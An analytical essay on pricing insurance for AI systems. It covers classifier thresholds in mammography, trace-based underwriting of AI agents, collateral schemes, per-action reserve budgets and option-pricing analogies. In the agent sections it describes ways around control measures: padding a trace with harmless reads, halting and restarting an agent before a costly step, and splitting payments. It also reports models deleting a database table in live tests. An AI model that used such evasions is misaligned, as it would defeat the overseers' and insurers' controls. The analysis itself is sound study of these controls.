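Suppose the insurer pays at most $100,000 per claim and $2 million a year, sets θ at 20%, and charges 10% a year on the gap between the CVaR of its payouts and their average. At the 2% threshold, the payouts are $240,000 in an ordinary year, $350,000 in a bad one and $700,000 in a severe one. They average $258,000, so the first part of the premium is $309,600. Their CVaR is $490,000, so the capital charge is $23,200 and the premium is $332,800. At the 50% threshold, expected payouts fall to $236,900, but the capital charge rises to about $92,600 and the premium to $376,900. The vendor therefore saves about $44,000 by accepting the 2% threshold.

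The saving depends on the policy's limits. If the insurer pays at most $500,000 a year, the premium is $320,400 at the 2% threshold but only about $268,400 at 50%. Most of the severe year's loss then falls on the vendor, or on patients if the vendor goes bankrupt, so the insurer has no financial reason to ask for the safer setting. The insurer is a useful supervisor of the threshold only if it bears enough of the loss in severe years.

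### The mammography study

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki test their theory on the medical malpractice risk of using a classifier to detect breast cancer, in both screening and diagnosis. In screening, the classifier reads scans of women without symptoms, few of whom have cancer. In diagnosis, it assesses cases that already look suspicious, so cancer is much more common.

In screening, CVaR is 77% higher at the threshold that maximises accuracy than at the threshold that minimises CVaR. In diagnosis it is 297% higher, or nearly four times as large. Switching from the accuracy-maximising threshold to the CVaR-minimising one therefore cuts CVaR by 44% in screening and 75% in diagnosis. These percentages are relative, so they don't give the size of the loss in dollars.

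These figures probably overstate what an insurer could achieve at a real clinic, because doctors do not try to maximise accuracy. Radiologists generally recommend follow-up if they put the risk of cancer above 2%. By the formula d / (c + d), this threshold implies they treat a missed cancer as 49 times as bad as a needless follow-up. A vendor that copied their rule would already have removed much of the excess tail risk. The comparison is more informative for products whose developers tune for accuracy and leave the threshold at 50%.

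The study also estimates how much a vendor gains from the contract, compared with having no contract. Vendors that already set their threshold well, which the paper calls well-calibrated, gain 7–8%. Poorly calibrated vendors gain up to 105%, while those whose thresholds are only partly aligned with the insurer's may lose. An earlier version of the paper reported gains of 14–16% for well-calibrated vendors and up to 65% for poorly calibrated ones, and found that the right threshold could reduce tail risk up to 13-fold. Such large changes between versions suggest that the results depend heavily on modelling choices, so an insurer should not apply the percentages to another product.

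The earlier version attributed the large gains for poorly calibrated vendors to risk transfer, mandatory recalibration and relief from regulatory capital requirements. But recalibration here means moving the threshold, which a vendor can do without buying insurance. In the example, suppose the vendor's yearly cost of risk is its expected loss plus 10% of the gap between its expected loss and its CVaR. Uninsured at the 50% threshold, this cost is $387,800. The contract reduces it by about 10%, to $347,300, including the part of severe losses that the vendor still bears. Moving the threshold to 2% without buying insurance would reduce it to $295,700. The contract therefore looks worthwhile only for a vendor that would otherwise have left its threshold alone.

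A vendor with a reasonable threshold can lose by buying the same contract. At the 3.8% threshold that minimises expected loss, the classifier misses 13 cancers and causes 128 needless follow-ups. The vendor's cost of risk without insurance is then about $312,800, so the contract makes it 11% worse off. It must pay the insurer's loading and accept hundreds of extra follow-ups, and the reduction in tail risk is too small to make up for both.

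Even the vendor already at 2% loses in this example, because its own capital costs no more than the insurer's. If capital cost the vendor 40% a year, which is conceivable for a young company, the contract would save it about 5%. An insurer can offer that kind of saving by spreading many unrelated risks over the same capital, but a vendor cannot get it by adjusting its own settings.

### Stable data and declining performance

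The basic calculation assumes that the data stay stable during the contract. If the clinic begins to serve older women and 100 scans a year show cancer instead of 50, a classifier with the same 90% sensitivity will miss 10 cancers instead of 5, and CVaR will rise from $590,000 to about $980,000.

The classifier can also get worse at its task, for example after a clinic buys scanners whose images differ from the ones it learned from. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki extend their analysis to models whose performance degrades, and *Insuring Algorithmic Operations* includes drift-adjusted error rates and stress scenarios. Suppose the classifier misses cancers at a rate of 5 a year when the policy starts, and the rate rises steadily to 15 a year by the end, so it misses about 10 over the year. If needless follow-ups stay at 400, the expected loss is $326,000, which is 24% more than the opening error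 rates imply, and CVaR is again about $980,000, which is 66% more.

The insurer could charge for the expected decline in advance, or it could sell shorter contracts. If it measured the error rates accurately every quarter and repriced each time, the annual rate of missed cancers would rise by only 2.5 between measurements. The insurer would then underestimate the year's total by about 1.25 missed cancers, compared with 5 under an annual contract priced from the opening rates. The vendor could also lower the threshold as the classifier declined, which would catch some of the cancers it would otherwise miss but cause more needless follow-ups. The right threshold may therefore change during the year, and a policy that fixes it for the whole year prevents the vendor from adjusting it.

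Measuring the error rates accurately each quarter is the difficult part. A clinic learns about a needless follow-up within weeks, but may not learn about a missed cancer until the woman develops symptoms or comes back for her next scan. Cancers are also rare, with only 50 in a year's 10,000 scans. If the classifier misses 5 of them, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% upper bound of about 20%. At 20%, it would miss 10 cancers a year, so sampling error alone could hide as much extra risk as the decline described above. One quarter has about 12 cancers, too few to tell a stable classifier from a worsening one. The insurer would have to pool results from several clinics or test the classifier on an archive of scans with known outcomes.

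### Known severities

The example assumes that the insurer knows the probability of each scenario and the cost of a missed cancer in it. An insurer can test a classifier on as many archived scans as it can obtain, but it cannot learn from those tests what a jury will award. If a missed cancer costs $300,000 in a severe year instead of $150,000, CVaR at the 2% threshold rises from $590,000 to $890,000 with no change in the classifier's behaviour.

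Whether severe costs occur together matters even more. In the example, a severe year raises the cost of every missed cancer. Suppose instead that each missed cancer independently has a 90% chance of costing $8,000, an 8% chance of costing $30,000 and a 2% chance of costing $150,000. The expected loss at each threshold stays the same, but a year in which most missed cancers are severe becomes practically impossible. CVaR falls to about $510,000 at the more accurate 50% threshold and $410,000 at the 2% threshold, so it is only about 25% higher at the 50% threshold, instead of 165% higher.

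The case for giving up accuracy in this example therefore depends largely on whether expensive claims arrive together. The insurer would have to learn that from court records and claims files, because the classifier's outputs contain no information about it. The insurer could reasonably test several assumptions and require a threshold that does tolerably well under all of them, even if it isn't the best under any one.

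### A threshold that the insurer can enforce

The contract also works only if the vendor keeps to the agreed threshold, which creates a moral hazard. Clinics dislike needless follow-ups and may switch to a competitor that causes fewer, so the vendor may be tempted to quietly raise the threshold after buying cover at the 2% price. The insurer would then carry more tail risk than it charged for.

The insurer can easily see such a change in the outputs. The classifier flags 445 of every 10,000 scans at the 2% threshold and 40 at the 50% threshold. In a random sample of 1,000 scans, the insurer would expect about 44 flags at 2% and 4 at 50%. It could detect the change within weeks without seeing any scores, but it would still need to check whether the clinic had started to see healthier patients, which would also reduce the number of flags.

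A clause that specifies only the 2% threshold would be easier to get around, even by accident. If an update halves every score, the classifier will pass all the scans that the old version scored between 2% and 4%. The vendor will still have complied with the clause, but the classifier will miss more cancers. The policy should therefore also specify results, such as a minimum sensitivity on a fixed set of test scans, and require the vendor to repeat the test after every update. *Insuring Algorithmic Operations* similarly treats model monitoring and documentation as conditions a business should meet before an insurer covers it.

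Human oversight, which Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki also analyse, complicates enforcement. If a radiologist reviews every flag and dismisses most of those with low scores, the clinic in effect uses a higher threshold than the one in the policy. The insurer would have to compare the flags with the follow-ups the clinic ordered. A tired radiologist who sees nine false alarms for every cancer may dismiss a real cancer, so a very low threshold could prevent fewer missed cancers than the classifier's own error rates suggest.

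Setting and checking a threshold requires no explanation of how the classifier reads a scan, although the 2021 version of *Algorithmic Insurance* let interpretability affect the contract's value. Someone does have to control the threshold, which is simple if the vendor's software produces a score and compares it with an adjustable number. It is harder if a clinic sends scans to a general-purpose model that answers only yes or no. The clinic could reword its instructions to make the model more cautious, but it would not know in advance how many more scans the model would flag, so the insurer would have to measure the error rates again for each new wording.

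## Pricing an agent from the record of its actions

A mammography classifier does one job, so a missed cancer costs about the same at one clinic as at another. An AI agent can do anything its tools allow, so the cost of the same mistake can vary widely between companies. Suppose two companies use the same coding agent, and it wrongly deletes a database table at each. At the first company, the table is a test copy that an engineer restores in a minute. At the second, it is the only record of a month's customer payments, so only that company has a loss to claim for.

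An insurer that charges one price for the agent overcharges the first company and undercharges the second. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the possible gap with a simulated market in which finance, coding, web support and document work are equally common. A failure costs $501,000 on average in finance and $4,100 in document work, and finance tasks fail about twice as often. Expected losses per task are therefore about $75,000 in finance, $2,900 in coding, $1,300 in web support and $290 in document work. A single price would be about $19,900 per task. Finance customers would pay about $55,000 less than their expected loss, and document customers would pay nearly 70 times theirs. In the simulation, the low-risk customers leave and the price rises towards the expected loss on finance tasks.

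An insurer could correct much of this by asking customers what work the agent does. Xu and colleagues go further and price an "episode", which consists of one customer, one task and the trace of what the agent did. They call the method trace-economic underwriting.

### Scoring a trace

The method starts with the agent's log. A program sorts every tool call into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting, and scores it on five dimensions:

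- irreversibility (α), from 0 for a read to 0.9 for a committed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion
- blast radius (β), which grows with the number of files, records or services the action touches
- uncertainty (γ), or how readily the agent would choose differently if someone ran it again
- timing (δ), which depends on where in the task the action comes
- attribution (ε), or how clearly the logs would prove that the agent caused a loss

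Fixed rules produce all of these scores, with no language model as judge, so a customer or claims adjuster can check and dispute them. The risk of one action is

r = α × [w₁ × σ(β) + w₂ × γ + w₃ × δ + w₄ × ε]

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights depend on the kind of work. For coding they are 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.25. For finance, half the weight goes to attribution, because so much turns on who was responsible.

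The score multiplies the other factors by irreversibility, which is zero for a read, so a read scores zero however many records it covers. This suits deletions better than exposures of private data or secrets, which can begin with a read. Xu and colleagues sorted 10,037 public cyber incidents into their loss categories, and 93.1% involved such exposures. The timing score also looks unsettled. One rule in the paper gives later actions a higher score, while another gives more weight to earlier ones because their effects can compound.

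The risk of the whole trace combines the average action with the worst ones:

R = 0.6 × (average of r) + 0.4 × (CVaR of r at 80%)

The CVaR term averages the riskiest fifth of the actions, so a long run of harmless steps does not hide a dangerous one. The probability of a claim is then p = σ(6R − 3). The 6 and −3 are defaults that an insurer would refit for each kind of work.

### One database migration, worked by hand

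In the paper's own example, a coding agent repairs some code that misreads dates and then runs a migration, which rewrites records in a live database. The trace has ten actions. Eight of them change nothing and score zero. The edit to the code scores 0.081. The migration has an irreversibility of 0.90, because the agent overwrites live records without a trial run, and its other scores are 0.85, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90. Its risk is

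r = 0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.621

The average over ten actions is 0.070. With 0.621 as the tail term, R is 0.290 and p is 22.1%. The paper puts $29,200 at stake, so the expected loss is $6,453. Its general premium formula is

Premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR of the loss at 95%

With θ at 5%, λ at 0.3, a CVaR of $18,327 and a $50 administration fee, the premium is $12,324.

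Some of this arithmetic is wrong. The riskiest fifth of ten actions is two actions, and the average of 0.621 and 0.081 is 0.351. Using that figure lowers p to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,780. But the CVaR is too low for the paper's inputs. If failures have a 22.1% chance and cost $29,200 on average, the worst 5% of cases are all failures, so their average loss cannot be less than $29,200. That would raise the premium to at least $15,586.

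A vendor that knew the formula could also get a discount by having its agent take extra harmless actions. If the agent made ten more harmless reads, the riskiest fifth would contain four actions, two of them with a score of zero, and p would fall from 13% to about 8%, even though the migration would be just as dangerous.

### Adding the customer and the contract

The migration example multiplies the probability directly by the amount at stake. The full method also takes account of the policy's terms:

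Expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here S is the cost of a failure, D the deductible, C the limit and ρ the share of each loss that the customer keeps. The factor v is a discount for losses that cannot be clearly attributed to the agent from the logs.

The table applies this formula to the same ten actions at four customers. The asset values and the rules for deductibles and limits are the paper's defaults. The other inputs are invented: a failure destroys 60% of the customer's exposed assets, v is 0.9, ρ is 10% and p stays at 22.1%.

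| Customer | Exposed assets | Cost of a failure | Deductible | Expected claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only analyst | $2,000 | $1,200 | $100 | $197 |
| Support team | $12,000 | $7,200 | $600 | $1,181 |
| Software company | $35,000 | $21,000 | $1,750 | $3,446 |
| Finance department | $250,000 | $150,000 | $2,000 | $26,493 |

The expected claim varies by a factor of more than 130, although the agent does the same thing each time. Only the probability and the attribution discount come from the trace. The rest comes from the customer's accounts and the policy wording, as the cost of a refund error did for the retailer.

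Xu and colleagues check their scale of costs against 31 public cases. The $812 that Air Canada had to pay Moffatt is near the bottom, and the 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, projected to cost $2.3 billion, is at the top. Few of the cases they name involved AI, and none shows how often agents cause such losses.

### What the tests measured

The largest test used 25,000 synthetic episodes. A flat price missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while a price based on the customer, the task and the trace missed it by $569. A price based on the customer and task alone was also more accurate than the flat price, so part of the improvement doesn't depend on the trace.

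The $569 error is measured against simulated losses, not paid claims, which insurers do not yet have many of. For each task, the simulator draws a hidden failure probability and generates a trace whose action scores are mostly noisy copies of that probability. It sets the "true" loss at the same probability times the average severity for that kind of work. The test therefore measures how well the pricing formula recovers a number already built into the trace. Real traces may contain far less information about future losses.

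The evidence from real traces is weaker. Xu and colleagues tested their risk score on 5,000 runs from SWE-smith, a public collection of coding-agent traces. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, and would be 0.5 by chance. Their model had an AUC of 0.637, compared with 0.676 for a neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls. They accept the lower figure because an adjuster can trace their score back to particular actions. That is a reasonable trade, since the gap is small and an insurer has to defend its prices to customers.

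But the paper also lists an AUC of 0.548 for R on its own. Turning R into a probability with σ(6R − 3) leaves the order of the traces unchanged, so it cannot raise the AUC. The model that scored 0.637 must therefore use more information than the R in the premium formula, and R alone is barely better than chance. The direction of the relationship can also reverse. In a small trial on customer-service tasks, the paper reports that runs with little action could fail because company policy had blocked the agent from acting. A failed coding task is also only a stand-in for a claim, since many failed tasks cause no loss.

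To audit the economic labels, an expert reviewed 300 traces that already had suggested labels and accepted 295 unchanged. This may overstate the agreement, because reviewers tend to accept the answers suggested to them. The reviewed risk category matched the fixed rule in 92.7% of cases, but the explanation of the loss received a full "yes" in only 53.7% and a "partial" in the rest. The audit supports the claim that the rules are sensible, but it cannot show that a loss labelled $20,000 would have cost that much.

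### Why the role has to be bounded

An insurer can learn prices from past traces only if future traces resemble them. Xu and colleagues express this in a theorem about how many past episodes an insurer needs before trace-based pricing reliably beats a flat price. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number grows with

B⁴ × G⁴ × d / Δ²

where B is the largest possible claim, G limits the size of the features that describe a trace, and d is the number of those features. Δ measures how much expected claims vary among users of the same product. If they don't vary, the trace adds nothing and no amount of data will help.

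A bounded role limits d. If the role fixes the kind of task, the permissions and the maximum length of a trace, d is at most the number of features per action times the maximum number of actions. With five features per action, that limit is 250 for 50 actions and 2,500 for 500 actions, and the insurer needs ten times as many past episodes in the second case. The refund agent has such a role because it only reads requests, looks up orders and issues payments. If the retailer also gave the model access to email, payroll and the website's code, d would have no obvious limit.

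The theorem does not prove that general-purpose agents are uninsurable, because it assumes independent episodes and linear pricing rules and gives no usable sample size. An insurer could also compress a general-purpose agent's behaviour into a short list of features. The paper's contractual objection to this is a stronger argument than the theorem and does not depend on it. An adjuster could not verify why a trace was assigned to one risk class rather than another, and customers would not know which activities they had insured.

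### Transferring a loss and preventing it

Even an accurately priced policy only moves the cost of a deleted database from the customer to the insurer. To prevent the loss, someone has to step in before the agent acts. Xu and colleagues would step in whenever this reduces the expected claim by at least the extra cost of doing so. By default, they assume that an engineer's review costs $80. The migration has an expected loss of $6,453, so the review pays for itself if it reduces that loss by as little as 1.3%.

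The refund agent fails on 0.2% of requests at a cost of $150 per failure, so the expected loss is 30 cents per request, and reviewing every payment at $3 each would waste money. But suppose payments the agent makes before looking up the purchase date are wrong 10% of the time. The expected loss on each of those is $15, so reviewing them at $3 each would save money.

On 1,000 real SWE-smith traces, to which the rules had assigned customers and losses, pricing alone did not change the 95% CVaR. Intervening under the cost rule cut it by 72%, to $3,069, and interrupted 18.8% of the runs. A blanket rule against deletions, database commands and payments interrupted 25.7% and left a CVaR of $5,018. A panel of AI reviewers matched the cost rule but interrupted 51.3%. No reviewer stopped any of these runs, so the size of the cut depends on an assumption about how much of a loss a review prevents.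 The comparison between the rules is more informative because they all rest on similar assumptions.

An insurer can use a trace in different ways depending on when it sees it. Traces from past tasks help set the next premium. The trace of a task in progress can trigger a review. Once the task is over, its trace is evidence for a claim but comes too late to set that task's premium. Nobody could have quoted the $12,324 premium before the agent started, because it includes the risk of a migration that the agent had not yet run. The formula's estimate was 4.7% at the start and 5.9% just before the migration.

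The paper suggests stopping an agent when the estimate exceeds 15% and the next action has an irreversibility above 0.5. In the example, the estimate jumps to 22.6% at the migration, and the alarm goes off in time to stop it. If the tail term averaged the two riskiest actions, the estimate would be about 13%, and the agent would go ahead. The paper also describes a premium that rises and falls with the estimate. This premium would grow almost fivefold at the migration, so the contract would need a clause against halting the agent just before an expensive step and restarting it afterwards.

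Better information does not keep the insurer solvent either. With λ at 0.3, as in the migration example, premiums alone covered claims and expenses in only 23.8% of the simulated portfolios. Such a premium is at least 35% above the estimated expected loss, so a large pool of independent, correctly priced tasks should rarely run short. The result suggests that some losses in the simulation were underestimated, extreme or shared, and the paper gives a separate formula for shared losses. Raising λ to 1 lifted the figure to 79.8%, but insuring the migration, with $29,200 at stake, would then cost about $25,150, which few customers would pay. In the paper's synthetic market, the share of tasks worth insuring fell from 78.7% to 51.5%, though well-chosen interventions brought it back to 67.5%.

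### A premium and collateral for each job

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides the risk of a single job between an underwriter and the firm that provides the agent. Under its Agentic Risk Standard, a neutral account holds the provider's fee until the job passes a check. If the agent needs the user's money before anyone can check the result, an underwriter may also quote a premium and ask the provider for collateral. In the paper's example, a user wants to exchange US$10 for Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium is 20 cents and the collateral is $1. If the agent loses all $10, the provider forfeits the $1 and the underwriter pays the other $9, so the underwriter breaks even at a failure rate of about 2.2%.

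The standard leaves the estimate of that failure rate to the underwriter. In a simulation, Hua and colleagues suppose that the underwriter relies on an imperfect detector. If p is the true risk, the estimate is

estimated risk = p × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

If the true risk is 1% and the detector has a 5% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate, it flags 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.85%, of jobs. Nearly all the excess comes from false alarms on sound jobs. If the true risk is 30%, the same detector flags 30.5%, which is close to correct. An underwriter that set prices from the uncorrected flag rate would therefore overcharge its safest customers the most and drive them away.

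If the underwriter knows the detector's error rates, it can undo the distortion:

p = (estimated risk − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

In the example, this is 0.0085 / 0.85, which gives the true rate of 1%. When failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the detector's false-positive rate is really 4% and the underwriter believes it is 5%, the formula gives a negative risk.

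The error feeds into both the collateral and the premium. Collateral rises with estimated risk along an S-shaped curve, and the premium covers what remains:

collateral = amount × σ(s × (estimated risk − m))

premium = (1 + loading) × estimated risk × (amount − collateral)

For a job worth $1,000, with m at 20%, s at 10 and no loading, the collateral is $130 and the premium is $8.70 at the true risk of 1%. At 5.85%, they are $195 and $47. The premium can fall as risk rises. It is $100 at a 20% chance of failure but only $24 at 50%, because the provider then has to cover 95% of the loss itself.

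Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. With a perfect detector and no loading, users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their losses, excluding premiums, fell by 61%. With a loading of 100%, they bought cover for only 12.6% of jobs, and their losses fell by 24%. Some providers refused to post collateral, so their jobs never went ahead, which prevented between 12% and 23% of failures. Collateral can therefore prevent losses as well as pay for them, although the providers' willingness to post it was an assumption in the simulation.

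The underwriter ended the run without a loading $1,412 in debt, which the paper takes as proof that it needs one. One run is too little evidence for that, because with a perfect detector and a premium equal to the expected payout, the expected profit is zero, and another run could well have ended with a gain. A stronger result comes from a detector that misses every bad job. The premium then falls to zero, take-up rises to 82%, and the underwriter loses $67,483, so high take-up is not evidence that the price is right.

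The paper does not calibrate any of these figures to real transactions, and it identifies risk modelling as the bottleneck. Xu and colleagues criticise this kind of premium as too low. For the database migration, it would be about $3,732, against an expected loss of $6,453. But an underwriter that holds collateral expects to pay out less, so a premium below the expected loss isn't necessarily too low.

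### A reserve for each action

In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) moves the decision to the moment before each action. Each risky action uses up part of the agent's fixed budget. Because the budget limits what the agent can do, it protects the policyholder as well as the insurer, unlike a policy limit, which caps what the insurer pays.

The system sorts actions into seven classes: reads, additions, reversible changes, destructive changes, small payments, large payments and commitments to outsiders. Reads, additions and small payments go through without using the budget. Each of the other classes has a safe default: a reversible change becomes a preview, a destructive change becomes a log entry of the proposed action, a large payment becomes a draft for a person to approve, and a commitment to an outsider goes to a human operator. The reserve for an action is the estimated extra loss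 from taking it instead of its safe default, plus a safety margin.

Suppose the refund agent proposes a large payment with an estimated extra loss of $60 and a margin of $40. The system quotes a reserve of $100, sets that amount aside from a $500 budget, and issues a permit for that one payment. Just before the payment goes out, the system checks whether anything relevant has changed. If a colleague has refunded the same customer in the meantime, the permit is void. The $100 does not return to the budget even if the payment turns out to be correct. Five such payments therefore use up the budget, and any further ones go to a person.

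Chen proves that total losses will stay within total reserves with a chosen probability if each reserve is sufficient with a high enough probability. The proof adds up the probabilities that each reserve falls short, so it holds even if the losses are correlated. The assumption about each reserve is harder to establish. To reach 95% over 100 actions, each reserve has to suffice 99.95% of the time, and showing that directly would take about 6,000 comparable actions without a shortfall, by the rule of three. Chen has not yet verified the assumption on fresh data.

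The experiment most relevant to the retailer simulates a customer-service desk and also counts wrongly refusing a customer as a loss. With no controls, the average loss was $302. A fixed cap on individual actions left the agent 75% of its authority, weighted by the risk of the actions, and reduced the loss only to $287. A budget of 700 left it 77% and reduced the loss to $147, while a budget of 400 left it 63% and reduced the loss to $52. The desk had only five scenarios, so these results illustrate the trade-off between authority and loss but don't measure it for a real retailer.

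The budget needed to release half of an agent's authority ranged from 289 at this refund desk to 6,457 in a test with databases, where a single deleted table can be unrecoverable. A budget that is ample for refunds would therefore let a database agent do very little. Two sets of published traces, from simulated retail and airline agents, gave figures of 576 and 1,014. The range is approximate because the paper elsewhere puts the database figure above 8,000, beyond the budgets it tested.

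Chen also ran three models live on two database tasks, with five runs per model on each task. With a budget of 500, the system prevented all losses in the 30 runs. This was almost inevitable, because deleting a table required a reserve of about 6,359. The models differed in how often they proposed further risky actions after a refusal, and their ranking reversed between the two tasks.

The protection also applies only to actions that pass through the system. It does not stop someone who steals the credentials or finds another route to the database. Chen's stress tests showed that an earlier version of the contract let an agent avoid the reserve by splitting one large payment into several small ones. A stricter version adds such payments together.

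With a budget of 6,500, enough to cover deleting the table, two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, deleted it in all five runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five, and its average loss was $540, compared with $1,350 when it had no controls. The customer, task and contract were the same for all three models, so the difference came from the models or from chance, and five runs are too few to rank them. An insurer that prices by customer and trace should still ask which model the agent runs on, and review the price if the model changes.

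## The case for pricing AI risk like a financial option

Every premium so far has started from an estimate of how often a system fails. Sellers of stock options don't need the equivalent estimate. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date. Like insurance on the share, it pays out when the share falls below the strike. A call option gives the right to buy at the strike and pays out when the share rises above it. *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* (Black and Scholes, 1973) derives a formula for the price of a call that doesn't depend on why the share moves or what return investors expect from it. Perhaps an insurer can price protection against AI failures without understanding the model, as a trader can price protection against a falling share without understanding the company.

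The option-pricing method is already used well beyond shares. When Robert Merton and Myron Scholes won the Nobel prize in economics for it, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences said variations of it could value insurance contracts and guarantees, according to NBER's *Robert C. Merton and Myron S. Scholes Won Nobel Prize Economics 1997*. Econlib lists deposit insurance, pension insurance, student loan guarantees and offshore drilling rights among the uses Merton named in his Nobel lecture.

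The trader also doesn't need an elaborate model of the share. *Black-box model risk in finance* (Cohen, Snow and Szpruch, 2021) reviews the use of neural networks to price and hedge options, which is the reverse of pricing AI risk as an option. In one test it cites, a fixed rule that set the hedge at 0.9 times the standard amount for calls and 1.1 times for puts beat 14 of 16 models, including all the supervised neural networks when traders adjusted their positions daily.

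### An insurance policy as a pair of options

The likeness is exact where the payout is concerned. If S is the loss, D the deductible and C the limit, the insurer pays

(S − D)⁺ − (S − D − C)⁺

where x⁺ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The first term is the payoff of a call option on the loss with a strike of D. The second is the payoff of another call with a strike of D + C, which the policyholder in effect sells back to the insurer. Traders call this combination a call spread.

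Suppose the deductible is $50,000 and the limit is $200,000. The insurer pays nothing on a loss of $30,000. On a loss of $150,000, it pays $100,000, all from the first call. On a loss of $400,000, the first call pays $350,000 and the second subtracts $150,000, leaving the $200,000 limit. Xu and colleagues price traces with a formula that gives the same payout but is written differently.

A call option gains value when the outcome becomes less certain, and an insurer's expected payout rises in the same way when losses are near the deductible. Suppose a policy has a $50,000 deductible and pays at most $200,000. The insurer pays nothing on a certain loss of $50,000, but if the loss is equally likely to be zero or $100,000, it expects to pay $25,000, even though the average loss is the same. Near the limit, uncertainty lowers the expected payout. The insurer pays $200,000 on a certain loss of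 $250,000, but only $100,000 on average if the loss is equally likely to be zero or $500,000. An unpredictable agent can therefore cost more or less to insure than a predictable one with the same average loss, depending on the contract.

Option theory also provides a way to check an insurer's price list without knowing a failure rate. Two policies, one covering the part of a loss between $50,000 and $150,000 and the other the part between $150,000 and $250,000, together pay exactly as much as the single policy above. If the insurer charges $9,000 and $3,000 for the two policies but $15,000 for the single one, customers will buy the two. But the check only compares prices with each other, so a consistent list would still pass if the insurer doubled every price.

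### Merton's deposit guarantee

The closest precedent is a guarantee of bank deposits. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, treated such a guarantee as a put option. If a bank fails owing depositors $95 million with assets worth $90 million, the guarantor pays the missing $5 million, but it pays nothing if the assets are worth more than $95 million. The guarantor has in effect sold the bank a put on the bank's assets, with the debt as the strike price. Merton took the expiry date to be the next audit of the bank's balance sheet.

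Acker and Jacewitz's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* applies the model to four issuers of stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The main inputs are the issuer's assets, its debts and the volatility of the assets, or how widely their value fluctuates. The estimated price of a 90-day guarantee, expressed as a yearly rate, ranged from nearly nothing to almost 13 cents per dollar.

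Much of this depends on the capital buffer, the share of assets left after subtracting debts. The four issuers had an average buffer of about 0.9%, compared with about 9.5% for banks. If assets have a volatility of 2% over the quarter and the interest rate is zero, Merton's model gives a price of about 1.7 cents a year per dollar of debt for the issuers' average buffer and practically zero for the banks'.

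The best available argument for treating AI cover like a bank guarantee is that the guarantor doesn't need to know why a bank's loans go bad. It does need to know how much the bank's assets fluctuate, which it usually learns from a market. In *Pricing Risk-Adjusted Deposit Insurance*, Ronn and Verma (1986) infer the value and volatility of a bank's assets from the market value of its shares. Stablecoin issuers have no comparable share price, so Acker and Jacewitz used the trading price of the coins. There is no daily market price for the losses of a retailer's AI refund agent.

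The terms of the option may also be less definite than the formula suggests, as bank guarantees show. *Pricing deposit insurance in the UK*, a Bank of England study of eight large banks, points out that the rules for closing a failing bank vary, because the authorities' willingness to rescue one bank depends on the state of the others. The size of the loss from an AI agent similarly depends on when someone decides to switch it off.

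### Deriving a price by replication

An option seller can ignore the chance of a fall because the seller can reproduce the option's payoff by trading other assets, which is called replication. Suppose the interest rate is zero and a share that costs $100 today will cost either $120 or $90 at the end of the period. A put with a strike of $100 pays nothing if the share rises and $10 if it falls.

A trader wants a combination of a shares and b dollars in cash that pays the same in both cases:

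120a + b = 0

90a + b = 10

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 30a = −10, so a is −1/3 and b is 40. A negative number of shares means the trader sells short, borrowing a third of a share and selling it, then buying it back later to return it. The sale brings in $33.33, so the trader has to add $6.67 to hold $40 in cash. If the share rises to $120, buying back the third costs $40 and nothing is left. If it falls to $90, buying it back costs $30 and $10 is left.

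This portfolio always pays the same as the put, so the put must also cost $6.67. If the put cost $8, a trader could sell it, spend $6.67 on the portfolio and keep $1.33 without any risk. If it cost $5, the trader could buy it and take the opposite position in the share and cash, for a sure profit of $1.67. Economists call a riskless profit like this arbitrage, and they call a market complete if traders can replicate every payoff in it.

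The calculation doesn't use the chance of a fall. The put pays $1 on average if that chance is 10% and $6 if it is 60%, but its price is $6.67 either way. Duffie (1997), in *Black, Merton, and Scholes*, explains that investors' beliefs and attitudes to risk do matter, but the share price already reflects them. If investors were nearly certain of a rise to $120 and cared little about risk, the share would not cost $100 today.

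Pretending that the share is a fair bet gives the same price. For its average future price to equal $100, the chance of a fall has to be two thirds, and two thirds of $10 is $6.67. This "risk-neutral" probability is a summary of market prices, not a forecast of how often the share will fall, so nobody could estimate it by counting past falls.

### The Black–Scholes formula

Black and Scholes made this argument for a share price that moves continuously. The simpler version with two possible prices came later, from William Sharpe, as Duffie notes. In the continuous version, the trader keeps adjusting the hedge, which is the offsetting position in the share, so that small gains on one side cancel small losses on the other. If x is the share price today, K the strike, r the interest rate, T the time to expiry in years and σ the yearly volatility, then

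Call = x × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

Put = K × e^(−rT) × N(−d₂) − x × N(−d₁)

where

d₁ = [ln(x/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ × √T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ × √T

and N(d) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below d. For a share at $100, a strike of $100, one year to expiry, no interest and a volatility of 20%, both options cost $7.97. At a volatility of 40% they cost $15.85.

The assumptions are that the share pays no dividends, its price moves without gaps, and its volatility is constant. They also include that traders can borrow or lend at a known, constant interest rate, sell short without penalty, and trade without costs, and that the option can be exercised only on its expiry date.

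Earlier formulas needed more information about investors. Black and Scholes observe that Samuelson and Merton's 1969 formula depends on an assumption about how a typical investor values gains and losses. Replication made that assumption unnecessary, because every trader would pay the same price for the portfolio that copies the option.

### Taking away the traded share

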